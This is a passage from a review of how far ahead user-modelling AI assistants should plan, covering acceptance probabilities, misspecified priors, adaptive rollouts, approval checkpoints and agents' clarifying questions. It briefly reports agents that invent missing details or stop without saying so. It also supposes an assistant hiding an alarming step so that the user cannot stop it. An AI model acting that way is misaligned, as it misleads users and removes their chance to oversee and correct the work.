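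Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that cannot see the whole state, just as an assistant cannot see its user's beliefs. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. The agent could not tell apart states in the same group. The fewer groups there were, the lower the discount factor at which planning further ahead stopped improving the agent's policy. When all the states were in one group, the agent lost nothing by considering only immediate rewards.

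They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard test, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon worked best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could work better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every horizon.

In the random problems, however, the agents chose each action from their latest observation alone. An assistant with a second-order model uses its user's earlier actions to estimate what she believes. If it does this well, it is less like the agents that could see very little, and it has less reason to plan only a short distance ahead. Tracking her beliefs may therefore be an alternative to shortening the plan.

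### Correct advice that makes things worse

Dieckow and Murena give a small example in which an assistant does harm by recommending the best plan. The user first chooses left or right. Left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Right earns nothing and leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right earns 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a total of 1.

The inexperienced user in the example would go left at once and earn 0.5. If she somehow reached the second choice, she would pick at random. Now an assistant recommends going right both times, and she accepts each recommendation with probability α. Her average result at the second choice is α, because when she ignores the advice her gains and losses cancel out. She gets there with probability α and otherwise takes the safe 0.5, so her average result is

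α² + (1 − α)/2

This is better than the 0.5 she would average without the assistant only if α is greater than 0.5. For any α between 0 and 0.5 she does worse, with a low of about 0.44 at α = 0.25. A user who never listens is unaffected, but one who listens occasionally may follow the advice into the risky part of the task and then ignore it when she needs it most. The photo assistant's user is in a similar position if she lets it empty her folders and then refuses to let it file the photos.

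Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that, for any acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which recommending the best plan leaves the user arbitrarily worse off than giving no advice. Their example resembles Dieckow and Murena's, except that a wrong turn after the first step brings a loss at every later step, and the route through the risky state earns only 0.1 more than the safe one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the user has to follow each recommendation with probability above 0.95 for the risky route to be worth recommending. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.994, because later losses count for more.

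Losses were smaller in the simulations of more ordinary problems, and depended on what people did when they ignored the advice. In one simulation, an algorithm advised an operator when to repair a machine. If the operator never repaired the machine when ignoring the advice, an algorithm that assumed the operator would always follow its advice did up to 13.3 per cent worse than one that allowed for the operator's behaviour. If the operator instead repaired the machine once it had broken, the largest loss was about 4 per cent. An assistant therefore needs to account for how likely its user is to abandon a plan partway and what she will do afterwards.

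Dieckow and Murena call an assistant "task-optimal" if it recommends what would be best for someone who always listens, and "user-optimal" if it plans with the transition function that includes the actual user. They state that a user-optimal assistant never makes the user worse off on average if it knows her habits and her acceptance probability. In their example, this assistant would recommend left whenever α is below 0.5.

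For a new user, the assistant has to estimate both. Dieckow and Murena's method works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over possible habits and acceptance probabilities.
2. Draw several possible users from it, and work out the user-optimal policy for each.
3. Make a suggestion by choosing at random among what these policies recommend.
4. Observe what the user does, update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and repeat.

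The update takes into account that people sometimes do what an assistant suggests because they were going to do it anyway. Suppose the assistant thinks α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the user does what it suggests. If she had a 0.9 probability of doing so unprompted, the probability that α is 0.8 rises only from 0.5 to 0.52. If she had a 0.1 probability of doing so unprompted, the probability that α is 0.8 rises to 0.75. An assistant that counted every match as a sign of trust would overestimate α most when the user was already likely to do what it suggested.

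Dieckow and Murena tested the method with simulated users on a grid. Users had to reach a target worth 1 point, each step cost 0.01, and landmarks attracted or repelled them. There were five experiments:

- With known users and 20 random arrangements of likes and dislikes, user-optimal advice gave better and more consistent results than task-optimal advice, particularly when users rarely accepted suggestions.
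- When the researchers gave the assistant wrong information about the user, results were worst if it greatly overestimated her acceptance probability.
- With unknown users who accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, on a grid with strongly repellent areas, the learning assistant did significantly better than the task-optimal one. It did about as well as an assistant that knew the user from the start.
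- With a user who moved at random, which the method had not allowed for, the learning assistant did about as well as the task-optimal one.
- When acceptance fell over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

The study is a three-page extended abstract about a toy problem, and no people took part. The random user was a fairly easy test of robustness, because the assistant only had to match a baseline that ignored the user's behaviour. The results are good evidence that an assistant should not plan as if its user will always cooperate. But Dieckow and Murena did not vary the planning horizon, and α does not describe what the user believes.

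### Low acceptance and uncertain acceptance

The examples so far mostly support short plans when the user is unlikely to cooperate, rather than when the assistant is unsure about the user. Dieckow and Murena's example can distinguish these two cases.

If the assistant knows that α is 0.4, recommending right twice gives an average of 0.46, so the safe option, worth 0.5, is better. If it knows only that α is between 0 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, the average α is still 0.4, but the longer plan is now worth 0.51, so being less sure about the user makes the longer plan the better choice.

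This happens because the same α governs both decisions. The user reaches the risky second choice only if she accepted the first recommendation, and people who accept one recommendation are more likely to be people who accept most of them. Among users who reach the second choice, the average α is 0.53 instead of 0.4. The assistant doesn't have to learn anything or change its advice to benefit from this. In general, if α has mean m and variance v, the longer plan is worth

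m² + v + (1 − m)/2

so uncertainty about α, as measured by its variance, adds directly to the plan's value.

The effect disappears if the user's willingness to accept varies randomly and independently from one step to the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that only the average acceptance matters in that case, so the longer plan is worth 0.46 again. A belief about the assistant usually lasts longer than one step, so the version with a constant α probably fits a second-order model better.

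The effect can be large. Half of the photo assistant's users approve each step with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.2. An assistant that used the average, 0.55, at every step would estimate that a plan needing five approvals has a 5 per cent chance of success. The true figure is 30 per cent, because users of the more willing type usually approve all five. This assistant is a certainty-equivalent planner, but its mistake makes it avoid long plans, and an even shorter planning horizon would not correct the mistake.

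Uncertainty can also lower the value of a longer plan. Suppose a two-step plan is worth 2 points if the user accepts the first suggestion and rejects the second, perhaps because the second contains a mistake that she has to catch, and nothing otherwise. A one-step alternative is worth 0.4. If α is known to be 0.4, the longer plan is worth 0.48. If α could be anything from 0 to 0.8, the longer plan is worth only 0.37, because few users are both trusting enough to accept the first step and sceptical enough to reject the second. If the payoff depends on only one response, as in the original two-step reorganisation, uncertainty around the same average makes no difference.

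If a planner weighs its uncertainty correctly, knowing less about the user does not always make shorter plans better. Its only reason to limit its horizon is to save computing time, because if it looks ten steps ahead and finds that a one-step plan is best, it can choose that plan. This applies particularly to a Bayes-adaptive planner, which also accounts for what it will learn as it acts.

The answer changes if the assistant wants the best result it can guarantee the user. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that an assistant with this goal that knows only a range for the acceptance probability should plan as if the lowest value were true. The table applies both approaches to Dieckow and Murena's example, where the shorter plan is always worth 0.5.

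| What the assistant knows about α | Average value of the longer plan | Best plan on average | Best plan in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.4 | 0.46 | Shorter | Shorter |
| It is between 0 and 0.8 | 0.51 | Longer | Shorter |
| It is 0.6 | 0.56 | Longer | Longer |
| It is between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.57 | Longer | Shorter |

When α could be anything between 0.4 and 0.8, uncertainty makes the longer plan slightly more attractive on average but rules it out for a cautious assistant. Caution may be reasonable when the user could permanently lose photos, but it is a choice about how much risk to accept and does not follow from uncertainty alone.

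Dieckow and Murena's method lies between these approaches. It keeps a full distribution over users but plans for each user it draws as if that user were certain to be the real one. With α between 0 and 0.8, it would draw a value above 0.5 in three cases out of eight and recommend going right first only in those cases. Its average result would be 0.505, slightly worse than the 0.513 from always recommending right.

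### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

Even a planner that weighs its uncertainty correctly needs the right starting probabilities. If the photo assistant's model of its user leaves out the possibility that she fears for her originals, the assistant will attribute her reactions to something else, however carefully it calculates. The model is then misspecified, and more data may not help.

An agent's model of its user can be wrong in many ways. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) tested a robot with a theory of mind on simulated people who did not fit its assumptions. For example, the robot assumed that people plan as far ahead as it does, but some of the simulated people planned less far ahead or could see only part of the scene. An assistant that assumes its user plans as far ahead as it does might expect her to wait patiently through a long reorganisation because the final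 result is worth it.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured how much wrong initial probabilities can cost. They studied Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one possible world from its current probabilities and takes the action that would be best there. They proved that the wrong probabilities reduce its expected total reward by at most

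2H² × ε × B

where H is the number of decisions, B is the largest possible difference in average reward between actions, and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and right assumptions give to any event. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the limit is 2 points for 10 decisions and 8 points for 20. In the worst case, the loss really does grow with the square of the number of decisions.

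H in this result is the length of the whole interaction, not how far ahead the agent plans. An assistant that will work with someone for 20 decisions has the same H even if it plans one step at a time, and Thompson sampling in this setting does not look ahead at all. The result shows that small errors in an agent's assumptions can lead to large losses over a long interaction, but it doesn't show whether planning less far ahead would reduce those losses.

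*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) explains why the worst-case result doesn't contradict the usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent eventually overcomes poor initial assumptions. The guarantee concerns one fixed problem as time increases, while the worst-case result allows a different, harder problem for each length of time. The paper also points out that an agent that rules out an action never collects the data that could correct its mistake. An assistant that wrongly expects its user to undo all reorganisations will stop offering them, and a shorter planning horizon could make this worse.

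The best support for shorter planning with a misspecified model comes from an earlier study by Petrik and Scherrer. Jiang and colleagues credit it as the first to show that a short horizon can reduce losses when the model is wrong because of simplifications rather than too little data. Whether a shorter horizon helps depends on the direction of the error. In Dieckow and Murena's two-choice example, an assistant that is sure α is 0.8 when it is really 0.3 recommends the longer plan, and the user loses 0.06 points compared with the safe option. A shorter horizon prevents this loss. It doesn't prevent the larger loss of 0.24 points that occurs when the assistant is sure α is 0.2 but it is really 0.8, because the assistant already recommends the safe option.

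The claim that errors about the user favour shorter plans therefore holds mainly for certainty-equivalent planners with little data, and for planners whose assumptions make long plans look better than they are. No published source appears to apply the claim directly to second-order models. Çelikok and colleagues describe user models that contain the user's model of an adaptive system, but do not discuss how far ahead that system should plan. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) estimates how deeply players in a trust game model their partners and how far ahead they plan. It treats these as separate characteristics, and does not derive the best horizon from the accuracy of a player's model.

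Applying Jiang and colleagues' result to second-order models means treating the user's beliefs as part of the transition function that the agent has estimated from limited data. The theorem assumes that this function does not change, so the approach is reasonable as long as the user's beliefs stay fairly stable. But a user who watches a long plan unfold may understand the assistant better by the fifth step than she did at the first.

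## Choosing and revising the horizon during interaction

A user's beliefs can change while a plan is running, so an agent can choose its planning horizon again each time the user responds. The procedure below combines ways of inferring a user's beliefs with results on planning with an inaccurate model, but it is not itself a published method.

### A procedure for one decision at a time

1. Draw a number of possible users from the agent's current belief. Each one has a definite view of the agent, for example that it deletes originals.
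2. Go through each candidate plan step by step, and compute how likely each possible user is to let the step stand.
3. Stop at the first response on which the possible users disagree by more than a set tolerance. Ignore the rewards beyond that point and use a rough estimate of what the unfinished state is worth.
4. Choose the plan with the highest average value up to its stopping point, and carry out its first action or first few actions.
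5. Observe what the user does, update the belief by Bayes' rule, and start again.

Suppose the photo assistant samples 20 possible users and considers removing duplicates, then renaming some albums, emptying the old folders and filing the photos. All 20 would almost certainly accept the first two steps. When the folders are empty, 11 would wait with probability 0.9 and the other 9 with probability 0.2. The assistant stops planning there, so it doesn't yet count the benefit of filing the photos. It removes the duplicates, watches how the user reacts and samples 20 new users.

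The agent should compare click probabilities across possible users rather than simulated clicks. If it simulated one click for each possible user and half of them pressed undo, the users might hold two different beliefs, or they might all hold the same belief and press undo at random half the time. Only in the first case could more evidence about the user settle whether they would press undo. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for simulations in general, separating randomness in the world from uncertainty about the model. Its method tracks how far model error has corrupted a simulated future and uses this to decide when to end the simulation.

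The closest published method to this procedure controls robots that handle objects. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) describes how a robot can choose the number of actions to carry out before it plans again. The robot generates several action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a world model, and commits only as far as the predictions stay similar. The cutoff is the point where disagreement starts to grow faster, rather than a fixed tolerance. The method measures disagreement as a share of the total predicted change, because predictions differ more in absolute terms when a scene has a lot of movement. But it compares the outcomes of different actions, whereas the procedure above compares how different users would react to the same action.

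The procedure has six settings, and a designer can often recognise a wrong one from how the agent and its user behave:

| Setting | What it controls | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible users | Whether rare beliefs appear in the sample | The horizon changes although the user has done nothing | Planning is slow, and extra users never change the choice |
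| Tolerance | How much doubt about a reaction the agent can plan past | The agent rarely looks past one step | The user often undoes plans halfway |
| Maximum depth | The longest plan the agent considers | Plans keep reaching the limit while the possible users still agree | The last steps take time to compute and never affect the first action |
| Value of an unfinished state | Whether the agent starts a job when it cannot predict the end | It never starts a job that makes things look worse at first | It leaves many jobs half-finished |
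| Run length | How many actions the agent takes before it lets the user respond | She approves requests without reading them | She has to undo many actions at once |
| Rate of belief change | How quickly old evidence loses weight | The agent treats her as confused long after she has learned | One odd click reverses its plans |

These signs can have other causes. A user may undo plans halfway because the tolerance is too high, or because the agent is wrong about what she wants. It is easier to check whether the number of possible users is large enough. With 20 draws, a belief with a 5 per cent probability will be missing from the sample 36 per cent of the time, but with 100 draws, less than 1 per cent of the time.

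### The photo assistant's choice

Let b be the probability that the user understands the two-step reorganisation. She then approves it with an average probability of 0.2 + 0.7b, and with the payoffs of +10 and −6 the average value of the plan is

10(0.2 + 0.7b) − 6(0.8 − 0.7b) = 11.2b − 2.8

When b is 0.5, reorganising is worth 2.8 points, the same figure as earlier, which is just below the 3 points for removing duplicates. One correct use of the preview raises b to 0.73 and the value of reorganising to about 5.3, so the assistant switches to that plan. The two plans are equally good when b is about 0.52.

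This comparison depends on how well the assistant expects her to understand, not on how sure it is of that estimate. Another user might approve with a fixed probability of 0.55 because she pays attention only some of the time. Even if the assistant knows this exactly, the reorganisation is still worth 2.8. Uncertainty affects the choice only through the tolerance in step 3.

Suppose we measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the approval probability across the possible users, which is 0.7√(b(1 − b)), and set the tolerance at 0.25. If disagreement about the empty folders exceeds 0.25, the assistant ignores the +10 and removes duplicates.

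| Probability that she understands | Value of reorganising | Disagreement | Choice by average value alone | Choice with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.2 | 0.15 | Remove duplicates | Remove duplicates |
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 0.35 | Remove duplicates | Remove duplicates |
| 0.73 | 5.3 | 0.31 | Reorganise | Remove duplicates |
| 0.88 | 7.0 | 0.23 | Reorganise | Reorganise |

When b is 0.05, the possible users mostly agree, so the assistant looks two steps ahead, predicts an undo and removes duplicates anyway. When b is 0.73, the user loses 2.3 points on average because of the tolerance. The assistant would not reorganise until b reached about 0.85.

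If the designer trusts the list of possible users and their probabilities, the tolerance is useful only for saving computing time. It makes more sense when the list is partly guesswork. Disagreement among the predictions then suggests that the assistant has little relevant experience, in which case its average may also be wrong. However, agreement doesn't prove that the predictions are right, because the real user may hold a belief that isn't on the list.

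A more selective rule would ignore any disagreement that cannot change the next action. If removing duplicates is the best first step for every possible user, the assistant can put off the question of the empty folders. Research on coding agents gives some support for being selective. According to *CONTRA* (2026), the earlier method ClarifyGPT writes several sample programs and asks the user about differences in their behaviour, but many of these questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA* looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does and filters out the rest. It had the best balance of necessary and unnecessary questions of the methods compared.

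### Setting the horizon from held-out data

A designer can also choose one discount factor from past data. Jiang and colleagues tested this with cross-validation, a standard way to detect overfitting. They divided the agent's observations into three parts. They built one model of the world from two parts and another from the third. For each candidate discount factor, they computed the best policy in the first model and measured its value in the second, using the full evaluation horizon. They repeated this with each part held out and chose the discount factor with the highest average value.

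On 10,000 random decision problems, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data. None of the fixed values tested (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) was always best, because low values did badly with plenty of data and high values with little.

Jiang and colleagues warn that the method can be biased when the held-out data set is small. A model built from few observations contains less randomness than the real world, so a short-sighted policy may look better in the model than it really is. This matters for a personal assistant, which may have seen its user respond only a few dozen times.

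The designer could pool records from many users. Holding out whole users would then be safer than holding out single responses, since the assistant will have to work with new users. But pooling would give every user the same horizon, which would not change when a particular user showed that she understood the preview. Pooling may be more useful for setting a starting horizon or choosing the tolerance.

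### Horizons that depend on the situation

An assistant may predict its user well when it removes duplicates but badly when it empties folders, in which case no single horizon suits both jobs. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that sets a different horizon for each state.

Their program estimates the value of a state by simulating a few steps with its model, adding up the predicted rewards, and then adding a learned estimate of how good the final state is. They proved that the error from simulating H steps is at most

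K × Σ γᵗ⁺¹ W(sₜ), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here W(sₜ) is the model's average error when predicting one step ahead from state sₜ. K measures how sharply the estimated value can change between similar states. The sum has the same form as a sum of discounted rewards, so the program can learn to predict it with the same methods it uses to predict rewards.

K is usually unknown, so the program cannot calculate exactly where the error becomes too large. It therefore averages the estimates from all horizons, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E(h)/τ), where E(h) is the predicted total error over h steps and τ controls how strongly error reduces the weight. Suppose the predicted error is 0 for no simulation, 0.01 for one step and 0.05 for two. With τ = 0.01, the value Xiao and colleagues used, the weights are about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent.

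The test maze had four rooms. The program's model was right in three of them and predicted random positions in the fourth. The program learned to use a horizon of zero in the fourth room and longer ones elsewhere. This adaptive version learned significantly faster than a program with no model and outperformed versions with fixed horizons of one and three steps. A version that always simulated five steps failed to learn.

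The method did less well when the program had to learn its model at the same time. In tests on simulated moving bodies, it was no better than the comparison programs, because the model changed faster than the method could update its estimates of the model's error. Xiao and colleagues solved this by training the model only on the half of the data where its errors were smallest. This version outperformed all the others. An assistant that learns about its user as it works would face the same difficulty, and leaving out the responses it finds hardest to predict could also leave out evidence of a mistaken belief.

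Later work mostly supports varying the horizon but detects errors in different ways. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) reports that an earlier attempt to shorten simulations according to the model's uncertainty had little success. Its method trains a second program to adjust the length, using the model's error, the agent's performance and the remaining budget for collecting data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) again uses the model's uncertainty and reports substantial improvements on a standard set of simulated movement tasks. It argues that designers should ask where a model is reliable instead of how long to trust it everywhere.

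Other designs end simulations differently. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the maximum length and stops a simulation only when uncertainty passes a threshold, so simulations can stay long where the model is reliable. The designer sets this threshold relative to the uncertainty in the existing data. *ELVIS* (2026), a method for robots that plan from camera images, changes the weight of later predictions as uncertainty rises, partly to cope with objects that block the camera's view. A user's beliefs are always hidden, so an assistant might also do better by gradually reducing the weight of distant predictions than by cutting them off.

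Adaptive rollout lengths can have only a small advantage over a well-chosen fixed length. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared adaptive lengths with fixed lengths of 8 and 32 steps for training a world model. The adaptive version needed much less computation than the 32-step version to reach the same accuracy. The 8-step version was more accurate at the end of training, but its errors grew faster in predictions beyond 8 steps.

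Most of these methods change how far ahead a program simulates while it learns, and none of them models a person's beliefs. To use one with a second-order model, a designer would replace errors in predicting the next physical state with errors in predicting the user's next response.

### Plans that break off

A simpler alternative needs only the rate at which users end plans early. Suppose there is a probability h after each step that the user takes back control, and the plan then yields nothing more. If V′ is the value of the rest of the plan and r is the next reward, the value now is

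V = r + γ[(1 − h)V′ + h × 0] = r + γ(1 − h)V′

The effective discount factor is γ(1 − h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.1, it is 0.891. The planning horizon, usually calculated as 1/(1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to about 9.

Even a planner with a perfect model of the user, and so no risk of overfitting, should shorten its horizon by using γ(1 − h), because it will often not get to collect the later rewards.

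The formula leaves out any penalty for a break-off. If the penalty is c points, the planner must also subtract γhc at each step. In the photo example c is 6, so an h of 0.1 would lower the value of every step by almost 0.6 points.

It also assumes that h is the same for every user and every step. Suppose half of all users never break off a plan, and the other half do so with probability 0.2 per step. The average is still 0.1, but 55 per cent of plans are still running after ten steps, compared with 35 per cent if every user had an h of 0.1. The appropriate horizon is 100 steps for users who never break off a plan and about 5 for the others. If a user has not broken off a plan after ten steps, there is a 90 per cent chance that she is in the first group, so the assistant should plan further ahead.

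### Run length in language-model agents

Most language-model agents have no discount factor that a user can adjust during a task, so in practice designers and users control how long the agent runs instead. A designer can add checkpoints where the agent must stop, have the user approve a plan before the agent starts, or let the agent ask questions.

The frequently cited "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long the model runs or how many steps it considers. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model can complete half the time. METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contrasts this with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, where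 only about one turn in a thousand (measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops) lasted longer than 42 minutes. A model with a five-hour time horizon could still stop for approval after every action.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, argue that users need to know what an agent is about to do, and that good communication lets them correct misconceptions before the agent does something it cannot reverse. This is a reason to base checkpoints on the type of action instead of a fixed number of steps. The photo assistant could remove 50 duplicates without stopping, but show its plan before it empties the first folder, so that the user can object before her library looks worse.

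### How much users let an agent do

In Anthropic's records, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months as people gained experience. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Part of the pattern may also arise because experienced users give the agent harder tasks, or because people who dislike it stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

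The interruption rate gives a rough estimate of h. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found an average of around 10 actions per prompt. If users interrupt 9 per cent of turns of 10 actions each, h is about 0.9 per cent per action. With γ = 0.99, the horizon would be about 52 steps, much longer than in the earlier example. This estimate combines two datasets and treats every interruption as the end of a plan, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, after which the agent may well continue.

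Run length also depends on who makes the decisions. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user kept control of how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude also decided what to do. Prompts from experts in the task led to about 12 actions and those from novices to about 5. This difference between experts and novices remained after Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, among other things.

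An expert may write more precise instructions, which leave the agent less to get wrong. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which a language model judged from the transcript. An expert accountant can still be wrong about what a coding agent will do next. None of these datasets recorded what users believed about the agent, so they don't show whether longer runs were associated with more accurate beliefs.

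Approvals are weak evidence of what a user believes about the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans but only 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. Measured by Shannon entropy, an answer to a plan can therefore carry up to five times as much information as an answer to a single request.

People also pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace approval of each action by default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less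 careful than usual. Still, an agent that treated every approval as a sign of understanding would become more confident about its user as she paid less attention.

### When agents stop to ask

Asking a question can make a longer run safer, but only if the agent asks early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed necessary information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it to the agent at different points during its work. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the instructions did not make clear what to produce, and "input" means they did not specify which data to use.

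| When the agent received the information | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, information about the goal was very valuable at the start and almost worthless by the middle, while information about inputs was less valuable at first but stayed useful for longer. Gulati and colleagues conclude that receiving information after the midpoint is worse than never receiving it. Their own code-repair results contradict this, because even very late information was better than none. Each group had only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. The safest conclusion is that an agent should check the goal before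 it starts, which plan approval allows.

In the same study, three models each ran 100 sessions without being told to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 although it asked less. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this to their questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

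*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which all ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations grew longer. It also cites evidence that agents tend to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

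*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which missing details affect success in software tasks, and warns that excess questions can take up the user's time without improving the result. In the photo example, a perfectly reliable answer about whether the user understands is worth most, about 2.8 points, when b is at the crossing point of 0.52, where the assistant is least sure which plan to choose. The answer is worth 2.7 points when b is 0.5 and only 1.6 when b is 0.73.

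How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) ran the same small OpenAI model in two coding programs and found that the model asked about three times as often in one as in the other. The paper suggests this is because the first program gives the model a tool for asking the user. It also found that when agents stopped without acting, they hardly ever refused openly, but instead asked a question or left the task undone without saying so. A photo assistant that stopped silently after emptying the folders would leave its user with the worst view of the library and no sign that it was waiting for her.

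## When the agent should look further ahead

An agent that considers only the next reward never asks a question or offers a preview, because neither brings any reward by itself. It also misses other actions that reduce reward now but increase it later, either because the agent learns about the user or because the user learns about the agent.

### What a preview is worth

The photo assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that its user understands the reorganisation. If it has to choose at once, it removes duplicates for 3 points. Suppose it shows her the preview first. With probability 0.55 she uses it correctly, and the assistant reorganises the library, which is now worth about 5.35 points on average. With probability 0.45 she misuses it, and the assistant removes duplicates after all. The expected result is

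0.55 × 5.35 + 0.45 × 3 ≈ 4.3

The preview is therefore worth up to about 1.3 points of delay and annoyance. If the probability that she understands is 0.73, it is worth only about 0.3 points. If that probability is below 0.29 or above 0.79, the preview is worth nothing, because the assistant would do the same job however she responded to it.

To find this value, a planner has to simulate how its own estimate will change, as a Bayes-adaptive planner does. A long planning horizon alone is not enough. A certainty-equivalent planner could look ahead to the preview, the emptying of the folders and the filing, but it would plan as if its estimate were still 0.5 after the preview, so the preview would add nothing to the plan.

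The agent may also have to look past the next piece of evidence. Suppose the user misuses the first preview, which lowers the probability that she understands to 0.22. One correct use would raise it only to 0.43, still too low to justify reorganising, so a single further preview is worth nothing, and an agent that judged previews one at a time would stop there. But two correct uses in a row, which have a 21 per cent chance, would raise it to 0.67. The option of showing two more previews is therefore worth about 0.36 points, if each use is fresh evidence.

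The assistant can also learn from ordinary work. Suppose it has two similar libraries to tidy for the same user and no preview to show her. Reorganising the first is worth only 2.8 points on average, but her response is informative. If she approves, the probability that she understands rises to 0.82, and if she undoes it, the probability falls to 0.11. The assistant can then choose the better job for the second library, which is worth 4.85 on average. The two jobs together are worth 7.65 on average, compared with 6 for removing duplicates from both libraries. An assistant that planned one library at a time would remove duplicates both times and never learn whether she understands. However, this approach leaves the user with a failed reorganisation 45 per cent of the time.

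### Menus that the user has already learned

Changes to an interface can slow the user down before they speed her up. If a program moves a popular command to the top of a menu, she will first look for it in its old place. Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a menu program that takes this into account by planning sequences of changes. They describe two common alternatives, bandit algorithms and Bayesian optimisation, as myopic because neither plans over a series of changes.

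The program estimates how strongly the user remembers finding each item at each position. Every selection strengthens a memory, which then fades. It uses these estimates to predict how long she will take to find an item if she reads from the top, looks only in related groups, or goes straight to the remembered position. If the item has moved away from where she expects it, the program may add a penalty for surprise and assume that she searches the rest of the menu more slowly. It then simulates sequences of changes, with the option to leave the menu alone at every step, and adds up the time they would save or lose.

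These estimated memories are a narrow second-order model, since they describe only the user's beliefs about where things are on the menu. The program therefore comes close to combining such a model with long planning, but it does not adjust its planning horizon to how well it has estimated those beliefs.

Todi and colleagues tested the program with 18 people, who made 6,480 selections from menus of 15 items. Each person used menus that stayed the same, menus that adapted to how often they clicked each item, and menus that the planning program rearranged. Selections took an average of 2,162 milliseconds with the planned menus, compared with 2,283 with the unchanging menus and 2,298 with the click-based ones. The planned menus were significantly faster than both, by 5 to 6 per cent.

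Fifteen participants noticed that the click-based menus were changing, but only two worked out how. Some found the reordering confusing and could not remember where items were. Items below the top three positions took 2,799 milliseconds on average in these menus, compared with 2,454 in the planned ones.

The results support planning around what users have learned, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from looking far ahead. The planning program also knew which items belonged together, and participants said that its groups helped them search. A program with the same knowledge that looked only one change ahead might have done nearly as well. In a separate test on simulated users, the program found a helpful change in 92.7 per cent of cases, but the test measured helpfulness with the same user models the program had used for planning.

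The program can also make several changes before it shows the user the menu. Similarly, the photo assistant could empty the folders and file the photos, then show her only the finished albums. She wouldn't see the step that alarms her, but she also couldn't stop the job halfway.

### A robot that tests whether a person will adapt

When an agent knows a better way to do a job than its user does, it has to find out whether she is willing to change. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues studied this in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, using a robot and a person carrying a table out of a room. The pair could turn the table so that the robot faced either the door or the room. It was better for the robot to face the door because its sensor could then see the exit, but the person did not know this.

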